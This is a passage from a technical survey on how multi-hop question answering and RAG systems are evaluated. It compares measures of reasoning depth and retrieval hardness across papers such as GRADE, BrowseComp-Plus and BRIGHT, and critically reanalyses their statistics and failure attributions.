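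Writing out steps helps less reliably when a model has other difficulties. In *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026), four models had to find the right segment of a recording, work out the question in it and answer it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved all four models' scores on factual questions by 1.9 to 14.6 points, but on mathematics it helped two models and hurt the other two.

In mathematics, where writing out the work is normal, *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models solved the steps but failed the whole problem in 33% to 48% of the problem families tested, depending on the model. A review by GPT-5.5 attributed 22% to 29% of these cases to marking or formatting errors. Excluding those errors left 24% to 37% of all families tested.

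Some of the remaining cases are hard to explain except as a failure to combine the parts. On one problem, Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts. When the researchers gave it both intermediate answers, it still failed the full problem all eight times. Given the same material, gpt-oss-20b solved the problem in six of eight attempts.

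## Retrieval hardness: how difficult the evidence is to find

Retrieval hardness is how difficult it is for a retriever to find all the passages needed to answer a question. A model given the facts in its prompt only has to combine them, but a RAG system has to find them first, and it can fail at that step even if its reader never makes a mistake.

### Why a passage is hard to find

Sometimes the passage and the question use different words. Someone who asks why their knee clicks on the stairs may need a passage about "patellofemoral crepitus". This is a serious problem for BM25, a long-established method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embeddings should help because they compare meanings, but they also have trouble with indirect queries. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) includes a test on queries about stance, intent and irony, which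 are a known weakness of similarity-based retrievers.

A retriever is more likely to miss some of the evidence when it is spread across several passages. *Measuring Retrieval Complexity in Question Answering Systems* (Gabburo, Jedema et al., 2024) compares two similarly worded questions. A single page may well answer "Are lions bigger than tigers?", because people often compare the two animals. People rarely compare lions with freezers, so to answer the same question about those, a system would have to find the size of each separately.

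Similar but irrelevant passages can also displace the right one from the results. For the *Jaws* question, a passage about Jeannot Szwarc, the director of *Jaws 2*, matches the wording closely but concerns a different man.

Finally, some passages are easy to find only after an earlier step, like Spielberg's biography in the *Jaws* example.

### GRADE's similarity score

Lee and colleagues base their measure on the supporting passage that least resembles the question:

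D_r = 1 − min s(q, c)

Here s(q, c) is the similarity between the embeddings of question q and supporting passage c, and "min" is the lowest such similarity among the question's supporting passages. If three passages have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, D_r is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

The mean similarity is 0.6, which would give a score of 0.4. A question whose three passages all had a similarity of 0.6 would get the same score, although none of its passages is as hard to find as the one at 0.3. Using the minimum similarity instead gives the first question a score of 0.7 and the second a score of 0.4. Lee and colleagues prefer the minimum because the whole chain of facts may fail if the retriever misses one passage.

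They also tried a power mean, which gives low similarities extra weight without ignoring the others. With their exponent of −2, it equals 1 divided by the square root of the average of 1/s², where s is a passage's similarity. For the three passages above it is 0.45, so the score is 0.55.

To compare the three methods, Lee and colleagues took questions with the same number of hops, sorted them into four groups by score, and correlated the scores with accuracy. These are the averages across hop counts:

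| Topic and reader | Mean | Power mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, o1-mini | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Sports, GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Sports, GPT-4o mini | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Health, o1-mini | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Health, GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Health, GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The minimum has the highest correlation in five of the six rows, although the count in the paper's text is four. The paper lists the correlations as positive but reports that accuracy falls as D_r rises, so the correlations are presumably with the error rate or are missing their minus signs.

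The evidence for preferring the minimum to the power mean is fairly weak. Each correlation behind these averages comes from only four points, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.9 could arise by chance. The three readers also answered the same questions, so the rows are not independent. The evidence against the plain mean is stronger, because that mean came last in every row.

D_r does not account for competing passages, so adding a million distractors to the collection would not change any question's score. A passage with a similarity of 0.3 will rank first if nothing else in the collection scores higher, while one with a similarity of 0.7 may rank fortieth among close lookalikes. Questions that need more supporting passages will tend to have a higher D_r, because an extra passage can lower the minimum similarity but never raise it.

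### Checking what a search returns

Gabburo and colleagues run a search and examine the results, so their measure does reflect the competition. They define retrieval complexity as the difficulty of answering a question from the documents a retriever returns. Their pipeline, RRCP, labels a question complex or not complex in three steps:

1. A retriever that combines BM25 with a neural method fetches documents from Wikipedia and a collection of web pages.
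2. A language model called GenEval receives the question, the reference answers and each document, and estimates the probability that the document contains a correct answer. If any document reaches 0.15, the question counts as answerable from one document.
3. GenEval also estimates how relevant each document is to each word of the question. The pipeline turns these estimates into an entropy score between 0 and 1, which is high when the relevant information is scattered.

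A question is complex if no document reaches 0.15 in the second step and the entropy score is at least 0.80. For the question about lions and freezers, some documents would match "lions" and others "freezers", and probably none would contain the answer.

In one check, the researchers compared RRCP's labels with existing labels in four datasets. RRCP had an average F1 of 0.82, against 0.69 for a language model prompted to classify the questions. The second step alone reached 0.79, so the entropy score added little. However, most of the existing labels recorded whether a question combined several simpler ones, so this check mainly shows that RRCP can recognize multi-hop questions.

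In a more direct test of retrieval, annotators read the top five Bing results for about 500 questions and judged whether they were enough to answer each one. RRCP had labeled 88.7% of the unanswerable questions complex and 60% of the answerable ones not complex. The published percentages appear to add up to 100% only when read this way, although the paper's text describes 88.7% as the chance that a complex question was unanswerable. If half the questions were unanswerable, which fits the reported correlation of 0.508, that chance was about 69%.

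Accuracy was also lower on complex questions in most datasets. Mistral 7B, a small language model, correctly answered 3.1% of the complex questions and 56.3% of the others in MuSiQue, and 2.3% and 54.7% in Natural Questions. The difference was much smaller in HotpotQA (26.6% and 32.8%), and there was none in a set of questions from Quora, where the reference answers were poor.

Mistral answered from memory, though, so a failed search can't have caused these errors. Obscure facts may be both hard to find and hard to remember. The result supports RRCP as a general measure of difficulty, but it doesn't show that poor retrieval lowers accuracy.

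### Predicting whether a search will help

Information retrieval researchers have long tried to predict how well a search will work without knowing which documents are relevant, a task called query performance prediction. The simplest methods use only the query and statistics about the collection, such as the average rarity of the query's words. Others examine the search results. For example, widely varying relevance scores among the top results may mean that the search found something specific.

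Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, applied these methods to RAG. They measured retrieval's benefit as the logarithm of answer quality with retrieved passages divided by answer quality without them. On average the passages helped, but they made the answer worse for more than 30% of HotpotQA questions. The researchers then tested how well each kind of predictor correlated with the actual benefit, using three datasets, two language models, two retrievers and three measures of answer quality:

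| What the predictor uses | Range of correlations |
|---|---|
| The question and collection statistics | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Search results, without training | −0.06 to 0.31 |
| Search results, with training | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| The model's internal state before answering, with training | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Answers with and without retrieval, with training | 0.45 to 0.89 |

Retrieving passages only when a predictor expected them to help gave better answers than retrieving them every time.

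The benefit of retrieval differs from retrieval hardness because a search brings no benefit either when it fails or when the model already knows the answer. The low correlations in the first row therefore don't prove that hardness can't be predicted from the question. The best predictors use the tested model's own answers, so difficulty labels based on them would be circular.

### Benchmarks that make searching difficult

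*BRIGHT* tests only retrieval, so the answering model's reasoning errors can't affect the score. It has 1,398 real queries in fields such as economics, psychology and coding. Many of the relevant documents don't resemble the query. For instance, a programmer's question may require the documentation for a function that the programmer hasn't named.

BRIGHT's main measure is nDCG@10. Each relevant document in the top ten adds 1 / log₂(rank + 1) to the total, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. The score is this total as a percentage of the highest possible total. The model that led a general leaderboard with 59.0 scored 18.0 on BRIGHT.

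Retrievers trained for this kind of search score higher. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists 14.5 for BM25 and 24.4 for ReasonIR, both using the original queries. *RICE-PO* (2026) gives 37.2 for Diver, a system that also prompts a language model. Some of the shortfall may come from the benchmark itself. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) rechecked part of BRIGHT in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* and found that a fair number of the documents marked relevant were only weakly related to the query.

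*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how search affects final answers. It takes 830 questions from BrowseComp and gives every system the same collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators checked that the collection contained the evidence for each question, an average of 6.1 documents. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the web pages that a search engine returned for them serve as convincing distractors.

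GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly with BM25, 35.4% with an embedding-based retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and 93.5% with oracle evidence. The questions and the model were the same each time, so most of GPT-4.1's errors with either retriever came from the search.

Newer agents have nearly solved the original benchmark. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.9% for GPT-5.4 with a method that searches long passages but shows the model only the most relevant snippet of each. The same system scored 51.3% on a question set with a collection of 6 million Wikipedia articles and 68.4% on another with 553 million web documents. The two sets have different questions, and the second has only 57, so comparing the scores can't isolate the effect of collection size.

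A strong model may also remember answers it was supposed to search for. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions, some of them revised. The model answered 85.0% correctly when it searched the 553 million documents with BM25 and 52.5% without searching. It could therefore answer about half the questions however hard their evidence was to find. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes checking for this by removing all the evidence from the collection and seeing which questions an agent still answers.

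The cleanest way to vary search difficulty is to keep the questions and evidence and add more documents. Chen and colleagues expanded their collection to about 9.8 million documents and searched it with the full text of each question. They also retested Qwen3-32B, a language model that can write its own searches:

| Retriever | Documents | Evidence in top 5 | Evidence in top 1,000 | Qwen3-32B's accuracy |
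|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100,000 | 1.2% | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| BM25 | 9.8 million | 2.2% | 19.4% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 100,000 | 14.5% | 76.7% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 9.8 million | 11.6% | 64.2% | 7.1% |

The extra documents made searching harder for the embedding-based retriever, as expected, but easier for BM25. Chen and colleagues think the larger collection gave BM25 better estimates of which words are rare. Some of the new documents may contain unlabeled evidence, so the embedding-based retriever's recall may have fallen less than the table shows.

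### Whether the label holds for another retriever

These results are evidence against giving a question a fixed label for retrieval hardness. Hardness seems to depend on the question, the collection and the retriever together, so a question that is hard for one retriever may be easy for another. Gabburo and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure depends on the collection and on the quality of the search.

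D_r depends on the embedding model. If one model gives a question's passages similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, D_r is 0.7 with the first model and 0.5 with the second. Some models give nearly every pair of texts a high similarity, so raw scores aren't comparable between models. Sorting questions into four equal groups, as Lee and colleagues did, corrects for differences in scale, but models may still rank the questions differently. They name only one embedding model, so their results don't show whether the groups would predict errors with another model.

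*Failing Forward*, a 2026 conference paper, labels the worst quarter of queries hard for each of two retrievers, BM25 and an embedding-based one, and finds that the hard queries differ. It also compares them with the queries that language models answer poorly from memory and those on which an automatic relevance judge disagrees with people. About half the queries in each of the three groups are in neither of the other two. If the three kinds of difficulty were unrelated, 56% would be (0.75 × 0.75), so a query that is hard to search for is only slightly more likely than average to be hard in either of the other ways.

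The hardness label is even less reliable for agents that rewrite their searches. When each full question was the query, BM25 placed only about 14% of the BrowseComp-Plus evidence in its top 1,000 results. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026), GPT-5 wrote its own queries for a version of BM25 adjusted for long documents, and its searches returned 90.5% of the evidence in their top 1,000 results. GPT-5 saw excerpts from only 62.7% of it, so choosing what to read remained difficult.

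Hsu and colleagues' agent answered 74.6% of the questions correctly with BM25. An earlier GPT-5 agent had scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with an embedding-based retriever. This shows that BM25's earlier disadvantage wasn't permanent, but not that the two retrievers are equally good, because the newer agent also had better tools for reading results. On Zhao and colleagues' revised version of BRIGHT, BM25 similarly did poorly with the original queries but became competitive when an agent wrote follow-up searches, which used words closer to those in the documents.

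The agents in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) don't use embeddings and instead search the document files directly with command-line tools. D_r could still predict their failures if dissimilar wording also made their searches harder, but it wouldn't measure anything the agents compute.

The objection is weaker for whole benchmarks than for individual questions. BRIGHT is difficult for BM25 and for every embedding-based retriever mentioned above, even if they fail on different queries. A researcher can reduce dependence on one retriever by calculating D_r with several embedding models and keeping only the questions that fall in the same group under every model.

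Scoring each search separately makes more sense for an agent. The *Jaws* question may have a high D_r because Spielberg's biography doesn't resemble the question, but "Who directed *Jaws*?" and "When was Steven Spielberg born?" should both score low. MuSiQue and MemHop already provide the separate questions this requires, although an agent's searches may differ from them.

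## Testing reasoning depth and retrieval hardness together

Questions with more hops usually need more passages, which gives the retriever more chances to miss one. Suppose a retriever has a 90% chance of finding each passage, independently of the others. It finds all the passages for 81% of questions that need two, but for only 59% of questions that need five. Even a reader that never made a mistake would score 22 points lower on the five-passage questions, and a breakdown by hops alone would make that drop look like a failure of reasoning.

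A breakdown by retrieval hardness alone has a similar problem, because D_r, the score based on a question's least similar supporting passage, tends to be higher for questions that need more passages. The group with the hardest retrieval will therefore also contain many of the deepest questions. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare questions of different depths at the same retrieval hardness, and questions of different retrieval hardness at the same depth.

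Breaking down scores by a single dimension, such as number of hops, often gives an unexpected order of difficulty. In *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark that mixes text and images, models did worse on three-hop questions than on two-hop or four-hop ones. This is probably because the hardest kind of question, about sets of images, takes three hops.

The number of documents a question draws on can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) has 372 multi-hop questions, half with all their evidence in one document and half with evidence in several. Accuracy was 61.2% on the single-document questions and 75.7% on the multi-document ones, perhaps because multi-document questions often ask for a simple comparison, such as which of two events came first. Within single documents, accuracy was somewhat lower when the evidence pages differed more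 in meaning (correlation −0.26), but the number of pages between them made almost no difference (−0.06).

*FrontierFinance* offers some evidence that reasoning depth and retrieval are the right two dimensions to start with. Its language model judges decided which of two questions was harder overall and also compared them on five considerations. They rated the question with deeper reasoning as harder overall 88.0% of the time, and the one that needed a wider search 85.0% of the time. The figures were 74.2% for ambiguity, 53.0% for the length of the period covered and 35.4% for the number of companies or other entities, though the last two were low mainly because the judges often called those comparisons a tie. The same judges made all these decisions, so the agreement shows what they thought made a question hard, not what made systems fail.

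### One score for both

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *MHTS*, combined the two dimensions in a single difficulty score:

D = h − λs

Here h is the number of hops, s is the average similarity between the question and its supporting chunks, and λ is the weight given to similarity. With λ at its default of 1, a three-hop question with an average similarity of 0.4 scores 2.6, and one with an average similarity of 0.7 scores 2.3.

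At that setting, the formula almost always sorts questions by hops and uses similarity only to order questions with the same number of hops. Similarities between a question and its evidence normally fall between 0 and 1, so two-hop questions score between 1 and 2 and three-hop questions between 2 and 3. A two-hop question therefore can't outrank a three-hop one, however hard its evidence is to find.

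A larger λ would change the ranking. With λ at 4, a two-hop question with a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.8, while a three-hop question with a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.2. Hops and similarities have no common unit, so the formula gives no reason to prefer one value of λ over another. A combined score also hides how much each dimension contributed. At the same λ, a two-hop question with a similarity of 0.2 and a three-hop question with a similarity of 0.45 both score 1.2, although a system might fail the first because of its search and the second because of its reasoning.

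*MHTS* drew its questions from the novel *David Copperfield*, split into 505 chunks. A language model extracted claims from the chunks, combined related claims into longer ones, and wrote a question for each combined claim. A question's hop count is the number of separate pieces of evidence in its combined claim. A three-hop question may therefore need three facts that don't depend on each other, in which case its reasoning depth is not three.

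To test the score, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the reference answers with those of a RAG system that read three chunks. GPT-4o judged the answers on comprehensiveness, diversity and how well they helped the reader understand the subject. The reference answers won more often as questions became harder. Their win rate had a correlation of 0.93 with hop count and 0.99 with D. It dipped at some hop counts but rose steadily with D, and the researchers concluded that D is the finer measure.

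This is weak evidence for adding similarity to the score. The groups formed by D had 90 questions each, but two of the groups formed by hop count had only 41 and nine, so the uneven trend may be partly chance. Win rate also doesn't measure accuracy, since a short correct answer can lose to a fuller one. And the model that wrote the reference answers received up to six chunks, including ones chosen because they contained the evidence, which gave it an advantage unrelated to the difficulty score.

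### GRADE's matrix

*GRADE*, by Lee and colleagues, treats reasoning depth and retrieval difficulty as separate dimensions. It sorts questions into a matrix whose four rows correspond to two, three, four and five hops, and whose four columns divide the range of D_r into quarters, from easiest to hardest retrieval. Each of the 16 cells contains the system's error rate on questions with that number of hops and that level of retrieval difficulty.

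The questions came from English-language news articles published between July 2024 and April 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. A language model turned factual sentences into a knowledge graph, and a program sampled 400 paths of each length. After a check for ambiguous wording, about 200 questions remained for each hop count. For each question, a single search passed the ten most similar chunks to the reader model. The readers were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, all of which OpenAI has since superseded. A language model marked their answers.

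Error rates were much higher in the hardest corner of the matrix than in the easiest:

| Topic and reader | Two hops, easiest retrieval | Five hops, hardest retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Sports, o1-mini | 24.1% | 57.1% |
| Health, o1-mini | 22.4% | 63.6% |
| Science, o1-mini | 22.6% | 50.4% |
| Science, GPT-4o | 30.6% | 47.4% |
| Science, GPT-4o mini | 35.5% | 55.6% |

The paper says the gap between easy and hard questions is larger in sports, but o1-mini's gap was 33.0 points in sports and 41.2 in health.

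The number of hops alone made a smaller difference. Average accuracy fell from 68% at two hops to 48% at five in sports, and from 58% to 49% in health. If o1-mini followed the health average, hops would account for roughly 9 points of its 41-point drop in that domain, and most of the rest would come from retrieval hardness, which a breakdown by hops alone would not show.

### What the matrix can and cannot separate

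A matrix lets researchers hold one dimension constant while varying the other. *GRADE*'s main results instead follow the diagonal from the easiest corner to the hardest, where both dimensions change at every step, so the rise in errors shows only that the two labels together predict difficulty. The correlation along the diagonal exceeded 0.9 in all six sports and health matrices, but each diagonal has only four points, so a correlation must reach about 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

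The rows are more informative, because every question in a row has the same number of hops. Lee and colleagues report 24 correlations between D_r and accuracy within rows, one for each combination of topic, hop count and reader. They range from 0.43 to 0.98, and only six reach 0.95. All 24 are positive, though the correct sign is probably negative.

The consistency of these differences is better evidence than their size. If retrieval hardness had no effect, all eight rows for any one reader would change in the expected direction about once in 256 times. Retrieval hardness therefore probably matters at a given reasoning depth, though the data can't show how much.

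The columns are harder to interpret because moving down a column increases the number of passages a question needs as well as the number of reasoning steps, while the retriever still returns ten passages. With the retriever from the example at the start of this section, which finds nine passages in ten, a perfect reader's accuracy would fall 22 points as the number of passages needed rose from two to five, about as much as accuracy fell in sports. The match doesn't prove that missed passages caused the fall, but it does mean *GRADE*'s rows can't be read as levels of reasoning difficulty alone.

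Deeper questions may also contain more faults. A language model linked facts from different articles by labeling names as equivalent. In health, 50.8% of two-hop questions and 74.4% of five-hop questions depended on at least one such link, and in sports the share rose from 19.9% to 37.4%. One published example joins the fact that human cases of bird flu will persist to the fact that the virus "indicates" a potential reduction in its lethality. The resulting question is what the persistence of human cases indicates about lethality, which neither fact establishes. A reader could fail a question like this even if it can combine facts well.

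Outside the diagonal, the cells are not all in order. In some places a harder label goes with a lower error rate, which Lee and colleagues attribute to complex interactions between retrieval and reasoning. Chance could explain much of it, since an average cell has only about 50 questions. Even a perfectly ordered matrix can look like an interaction when there is none. Suppose a retriever finds all the evidence for 90% of questions in the easy column and 60% in the hard one, and a reader combines the facts correctly for 90% of shallow questions and 60% of deep ones. If neither affects the other, the error rates are:

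| | Easy retrieval | Hard retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 19% | 46% |
| Deep | 46% | 64% |

Harder retrieval adds 27 points of error to shallow questions but only 18 to deep ones, because some of the deep questions would have failed anyway. To look for a real interaction, researchers should compare the hardest cell with what independent failures predict:

accuracy(deep, hard) = accuracy(deep, easy) × accuracy(shallow, hard) / accuracy(shallow, easy)

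In the example this gives 54% × 54% / 81% = 36%, which matches the table.

The matrix also has no row for single-hop questions, so it can't show how errors change between one hop and two.

### The same questions with and without noise

A more direct way to vary the search is to keep the question and its evidence fixed and change how many other documents the system has to search. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) did this with 41 questions about a "data room", a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. The folder contained only the documents with the evidence in the clean condition, and all the documents in the buried condition.

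The designers declared each question to have between two and five hops, or linked lookups. For one three-hop question, an agent apparently has to find which version of a fund's mandate was in force on a certain date, find its clause on convertible bonds, and determine whether the clause permits them. No question lists its steps. Six models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.2) worked as agents, using command-line tools to search and read the files. Each model attempted every question three times in each condition.

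With clean evidence, all six models answered every two-hop question correctly. At five hops with buried evidence, their accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%. Going from two to five hops lowered average accuracy by 34 points even with clean evidence. Burying the evidence lowered it by 3 points at two hops, 13 at three, 14 at four and 9 at five.

Noise lowered accuracy on the longer questions more than it would have if failures were independent. The formula above gives an average accuracy with buried evidence of about 90% at three hops, 82% at four and 64% at five, but the actual averages were 80%, 70% and 57%. The simplest explanation is that longer questions need more documents, so an agent has more to find among the noise.

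Two of the models had the same average with clean evidence but different results by hop:

| Hops | GPT-5.6 Sol, clean | Muse Spark 1.2, clean | GPT-5.6 Sol, buried | Muse Spark 1.2, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 84.6% | 77.8% | 74.1% |
| 4 | 76.5% | 85.4% | 74.5% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 55.0% | 66.7% | 47.6% |
| All | 82.9% | 82.9% | 78.9% | 74.0% |

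With clean evidence, Muse Spark was ahead at four hops and behind at three and five. When the evidence was buried, its lead at four hops disappeared and its deficit at five grew from 12 points to 19. A buyer who saw only the two clean averages would have had no reason to prefer either model. The table is more useful as an illustration than as evidence, because the clean difference at five hops is only three answers out of about 20.

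Sánchez also points out that the six models' clean averages lie within 6.5 points of each other, while their scores on buried questions with four or five hops spread over 13.9 points. That comparison changes both hop count and noise, but the published scores also show the range when only one of them changes. The range is 9.7 points on four- and five-hop questions with clean evidence, and 13.0 points on all questions with buried evidence. Noise therefore seems to account for most of the wider spread, though chance can also widen the range when scores are based on fewer questions.

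The buried condition partly measures how long an agent may search. Claude Fable 5 gave 55% of its answers in this condition after its search budget ran out, and 72% of those were correct, compared with 87% of the answers it gave before reaching the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the limit for 20% of its answers, and four of the other models rarely or never did. Noise can also affect what an agent reads and how it uses it, and the audit does not identify which part of the process failed.

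All of this comes from a small study by a single author at a company, Toryx. Only seven questions have five hops, so each one is worth 14 points of that stratum's score. The hop counts are how many hops each question was designed to need, and nobody has shown that the questions can't be answered in fewer.

The marking is also in dispute. The grader looked for the reference answer, or a listed variant, inside the model's answer, and it rejected some correct answers in other forms, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". In a blind review, Sánchez upheld 30 of 34 proposals to overturn a mark of "wrong". Two of the 41 questions conflicted with their source documents. A third had a reference answer with a detail the question didn't ask for, and only three of the six models had included it. With the two conflicting questions removed, only Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro had losses from noise clearly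 larger than chance would produce. The audit therefore does not rank the models, and several of their developers have since released newer ones.

### A quiz where one hop was harder than two

The audit includes a separate quiz on reading charts and tables from images. It has 34 basic questions, each with one single-hop version and two two-hop versions. Five of the six models that took it scored 100% on the single-hop versions and between 91.2% and 95.6% on the two-hop versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.6% on the single-hop versions and 92.6% on the two-hop versions.

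A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is hard to explain by reasoning depth or the search for evidence. Every version gives the model the picture, and a two-hop version also requires it to read a value before reasoning about it. If Gemini had trouble reading the charts, its two-hop score should have been low as well. Something else about the single-hop versions, such as their wording or the expected form of the answer, may have caused the errors. Gemini's overall score of 84.3% would not have revealed the reversal, especially because two-thirds of the scored answers were to two-hop versions.

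### Splits that change several things at once

Many benchmarks have easy and hard groups that differ in both reasoning depth and retrieval hardness, without controlling either. The resulting performance gaps can be large but are hard to interpret.

Lithgow-Serrano, Kletz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing RAG System Capabilities on Financial Documents*, tested four RAG systems on FinDoc-RAG, a set of more than 600 questions about 46 documents from the bank UBS. Their abstract gives the leading systems an accuracy of 0.91 on extracting single facts and 0.44 on combining information from several documents. The figures in their detailed results and conclusion are lower, with a best extraction score of 0.84 and an average of 0.31 on complex synthesis, but the gap is about 50 points in both cases.

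The benchmark's nine levels differ in the number of facts a question needs, as well as in source and phrasing. Some questions came from full documents and others from summaries of related documents, and one level imitates the phrasing of people without financial training. Each question on that level needs only one fact. GraphRAG scored 0.21 there, while the other three systems scored between 0.65 and 0.80. On single-fact questions in ordinary phrasing, GraphRAG scored 0.74.

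Most of the systems did best on the level whose questions draw on several documents, which should have been among the hardest. The four systems scored between 0.75 and 1.00 on it. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues' human reviewers had found half of the questions they sampled from this level ambiguous. The level may also have very few questions, perhaps 12, since all four scores are multiples of one twelfth.

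Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026), in *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic*, compared 897 single-hop and 885 multi-hop questions in French about the politics of 1887. The best of four models, gpt-oss-20b, answered 58.9% of the single-hop questions correctly and 18.9% of the multi-hop ones. But the retriever also did worse on multi-hop questions, putting all the source passages in its top three results for only 15.5% of them, compared with 67.8% of single-hop questions.

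The sources also differed. Single-hop questions used only parliamentary debates, while multi-hop questions linked newspapers to the debates or to other newspapers. When a question needed two newspapers, about 81% of the top three results were still debates.

Pellet and colleagues blame both the search and the difficulty of reasoning across sources, but their figures better support the first explanation. The share of multi-hop questions that the model answered correctly was slightly higher than the share for which the retriever found everything, so there is little sign that combining the facts caused further errors. This comparison is rough because they measured accuracy on a subset of questions where a judge model and a historian agreed, and because other documents may have contained the same information. The judge could also be too lenient. In a trial of 50 answers, one version of it accepted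 16 of the 30 that the historian had rejected.

### Four axes for company documents

Two dimensions may not be enough for company documents, where the answer is often in a table or a diagram. Narita, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the 'Impracticality' of RAG*, a study by researchers at Fujitsu, label each question on four axes:

- Reasoning complexity covers the number and kind of logical steps, such as calculation, comparison or negation.
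- Retrieval difficulty covers how scattered the evidence is, how much material the system must search, and how far the question's wording is from the document's.
- Source structure and modality covers tables, charts and complicated page layouts.
- Explainability requirement covers how precisely the system must point to its evidence, up to the coordinates of a box on the page.

The third axis covers a difficulty that neither hop count nor D_r would measure. One example question asks how aircraft and satellite communications differ. The retriever needs to find only one page, but the answer is in a small part of a crowded figure, so a system can find the right page and still misread it. The fourth axis is a different kind of measure because it depends on the user's needs as well as the question.

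Their benchmark has 100 questions about 34 documents. They compared an ordinary RAG system with an agent that rewrites the question, filters the results and then answers, using GPT-4o mini in both. Overall accuracy was 9% for the first and 17% for the second. They then measured accuracy on the questions that counted as difficult on each axis:

| Axis | Ordinary RAG | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning complexity | 2.5% | 5.0% |
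| Retrieval difficulty | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Source structure and modality | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Explainability requirement | 9.1% | 17.2% |

Narita and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly improved the search and that reasoning remains the bottleneck, but this conclusion rests on very small numbers. The reasoning scores are consistent with a rise from one correct answer to two among 40 questions, and the retrieval scores with a rise from none to three among 25. The explainability scores match 9 and 17 correct answers out of 99, which would mean that nearly every question in the benchmark counted as difficult on that axis.

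The result also depends on how "difficult" is defined. A question counts as difficult on an axis if more than half of that axis's tags apply to it. On the reasoning axis, this favors questions that need many kinds of reasoning over those that need deep reasoning. A short question with a calculation, a comparison, a negation and a date might qualify, while a question that needs a long chain of simple steps would not.

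Each score in the table covers one axis, but the same question can count toward several scores. If a system wrongly answers a question that is difficult on both reasoning and retrieval, both scores fall, whichever difficulty caused the error. Narita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the axes interact. To do so, they would have to score each combination of difficulty levels separately, as *GRADE* does for two axes. Four axes with two levels each would divide their 100 questions among 16 combinations, with about six questions in each.

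## Telling retrieval failures from reasoning failures

A low score in a stratum shows which questions a system gets wrong, but not why. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) classified the errors made by A-RAG, an agent that searches repeatedly, on a set of 1,000 MuSiQue questions. In 81% of the errors on four-hop questions, at least one supporting passage was never retrieved. In fewer than 2%, the agent retrieved every supporting passage and still answered wrongly. Although errors on four-hop questions look like reasoning failures, training the model to combine facts better would have left most of them uncorrected.

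A failure mode is a kind of error with its own cause and remedy, and one stratum can contain several. A mark of "wrong" has at least five possible causes:

- The search never fetched a supporting passage.
- The reader received the passage but overlooked the fact in it.
- The reader found the facts but combined them wrongly.
- The system refused to answer although it had enough evidence.
- The answer was right and the marker rejected it.

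Whether a search counts as having fetched a passage depends on which stage of retrieval researchers check. In *SHREK*, Syahfaril, Doan and Joshi (2026) tracked the supporting passages for 500 MuSiQue questions through each stage of their retriever. The retriever starts from the people and things named in a question, follows links from them in a knowledge graph, and pools the passages it reaches. For 31.6% of the questions, this pool already lacked at least one supporting passage. Cutting the pool to the 30 most similar passages lowered recall, the share of supporting passages kept, by 5.3%, and a second ranking lowered it by 11%. Following links from the best passages recovered 5.6%, but the final limit of five passages removed more supporting passages. These figures can't be added into a total loss, because the first is a share of questions and the others are changes in recall. The reader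 model can't use a passage that enters the pool but misses the final five, so the log to check is the one that records what the model received.

### Two tests to run on every question

The first test uses that log. Researchers set aside the questions whose supporting passages all reached the reader, and score them separately:

conditional accuracy = right answers with complete evidence / questions with complete evidence

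If this figure is high and overall accuracy is low, retrieval is probably the problem. But the questions whose evidence is easy to find may also be easier to answer, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

The second test repeats every question with oracle evidence. Only the evidence changes, so a wrong answer that becomes right suggests that the reader could answer correctly once it had the right passages. Combining the results of both tests for each question separates more causes of error than either test does alone.

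Suppose a stratum has 100 three-hop questions and the marker accepts 55 answers. Researchers reread the 45 rejected answers and find that five are right, so the system really answered 60 correctly. They then check the log and rerun the questions:

| | Complete evidence | Incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 64 | 36 |
| Right with the system's own search | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong with the system's own search | 14 | 26 |
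| Right with oracle evidence | 55 | 27 |

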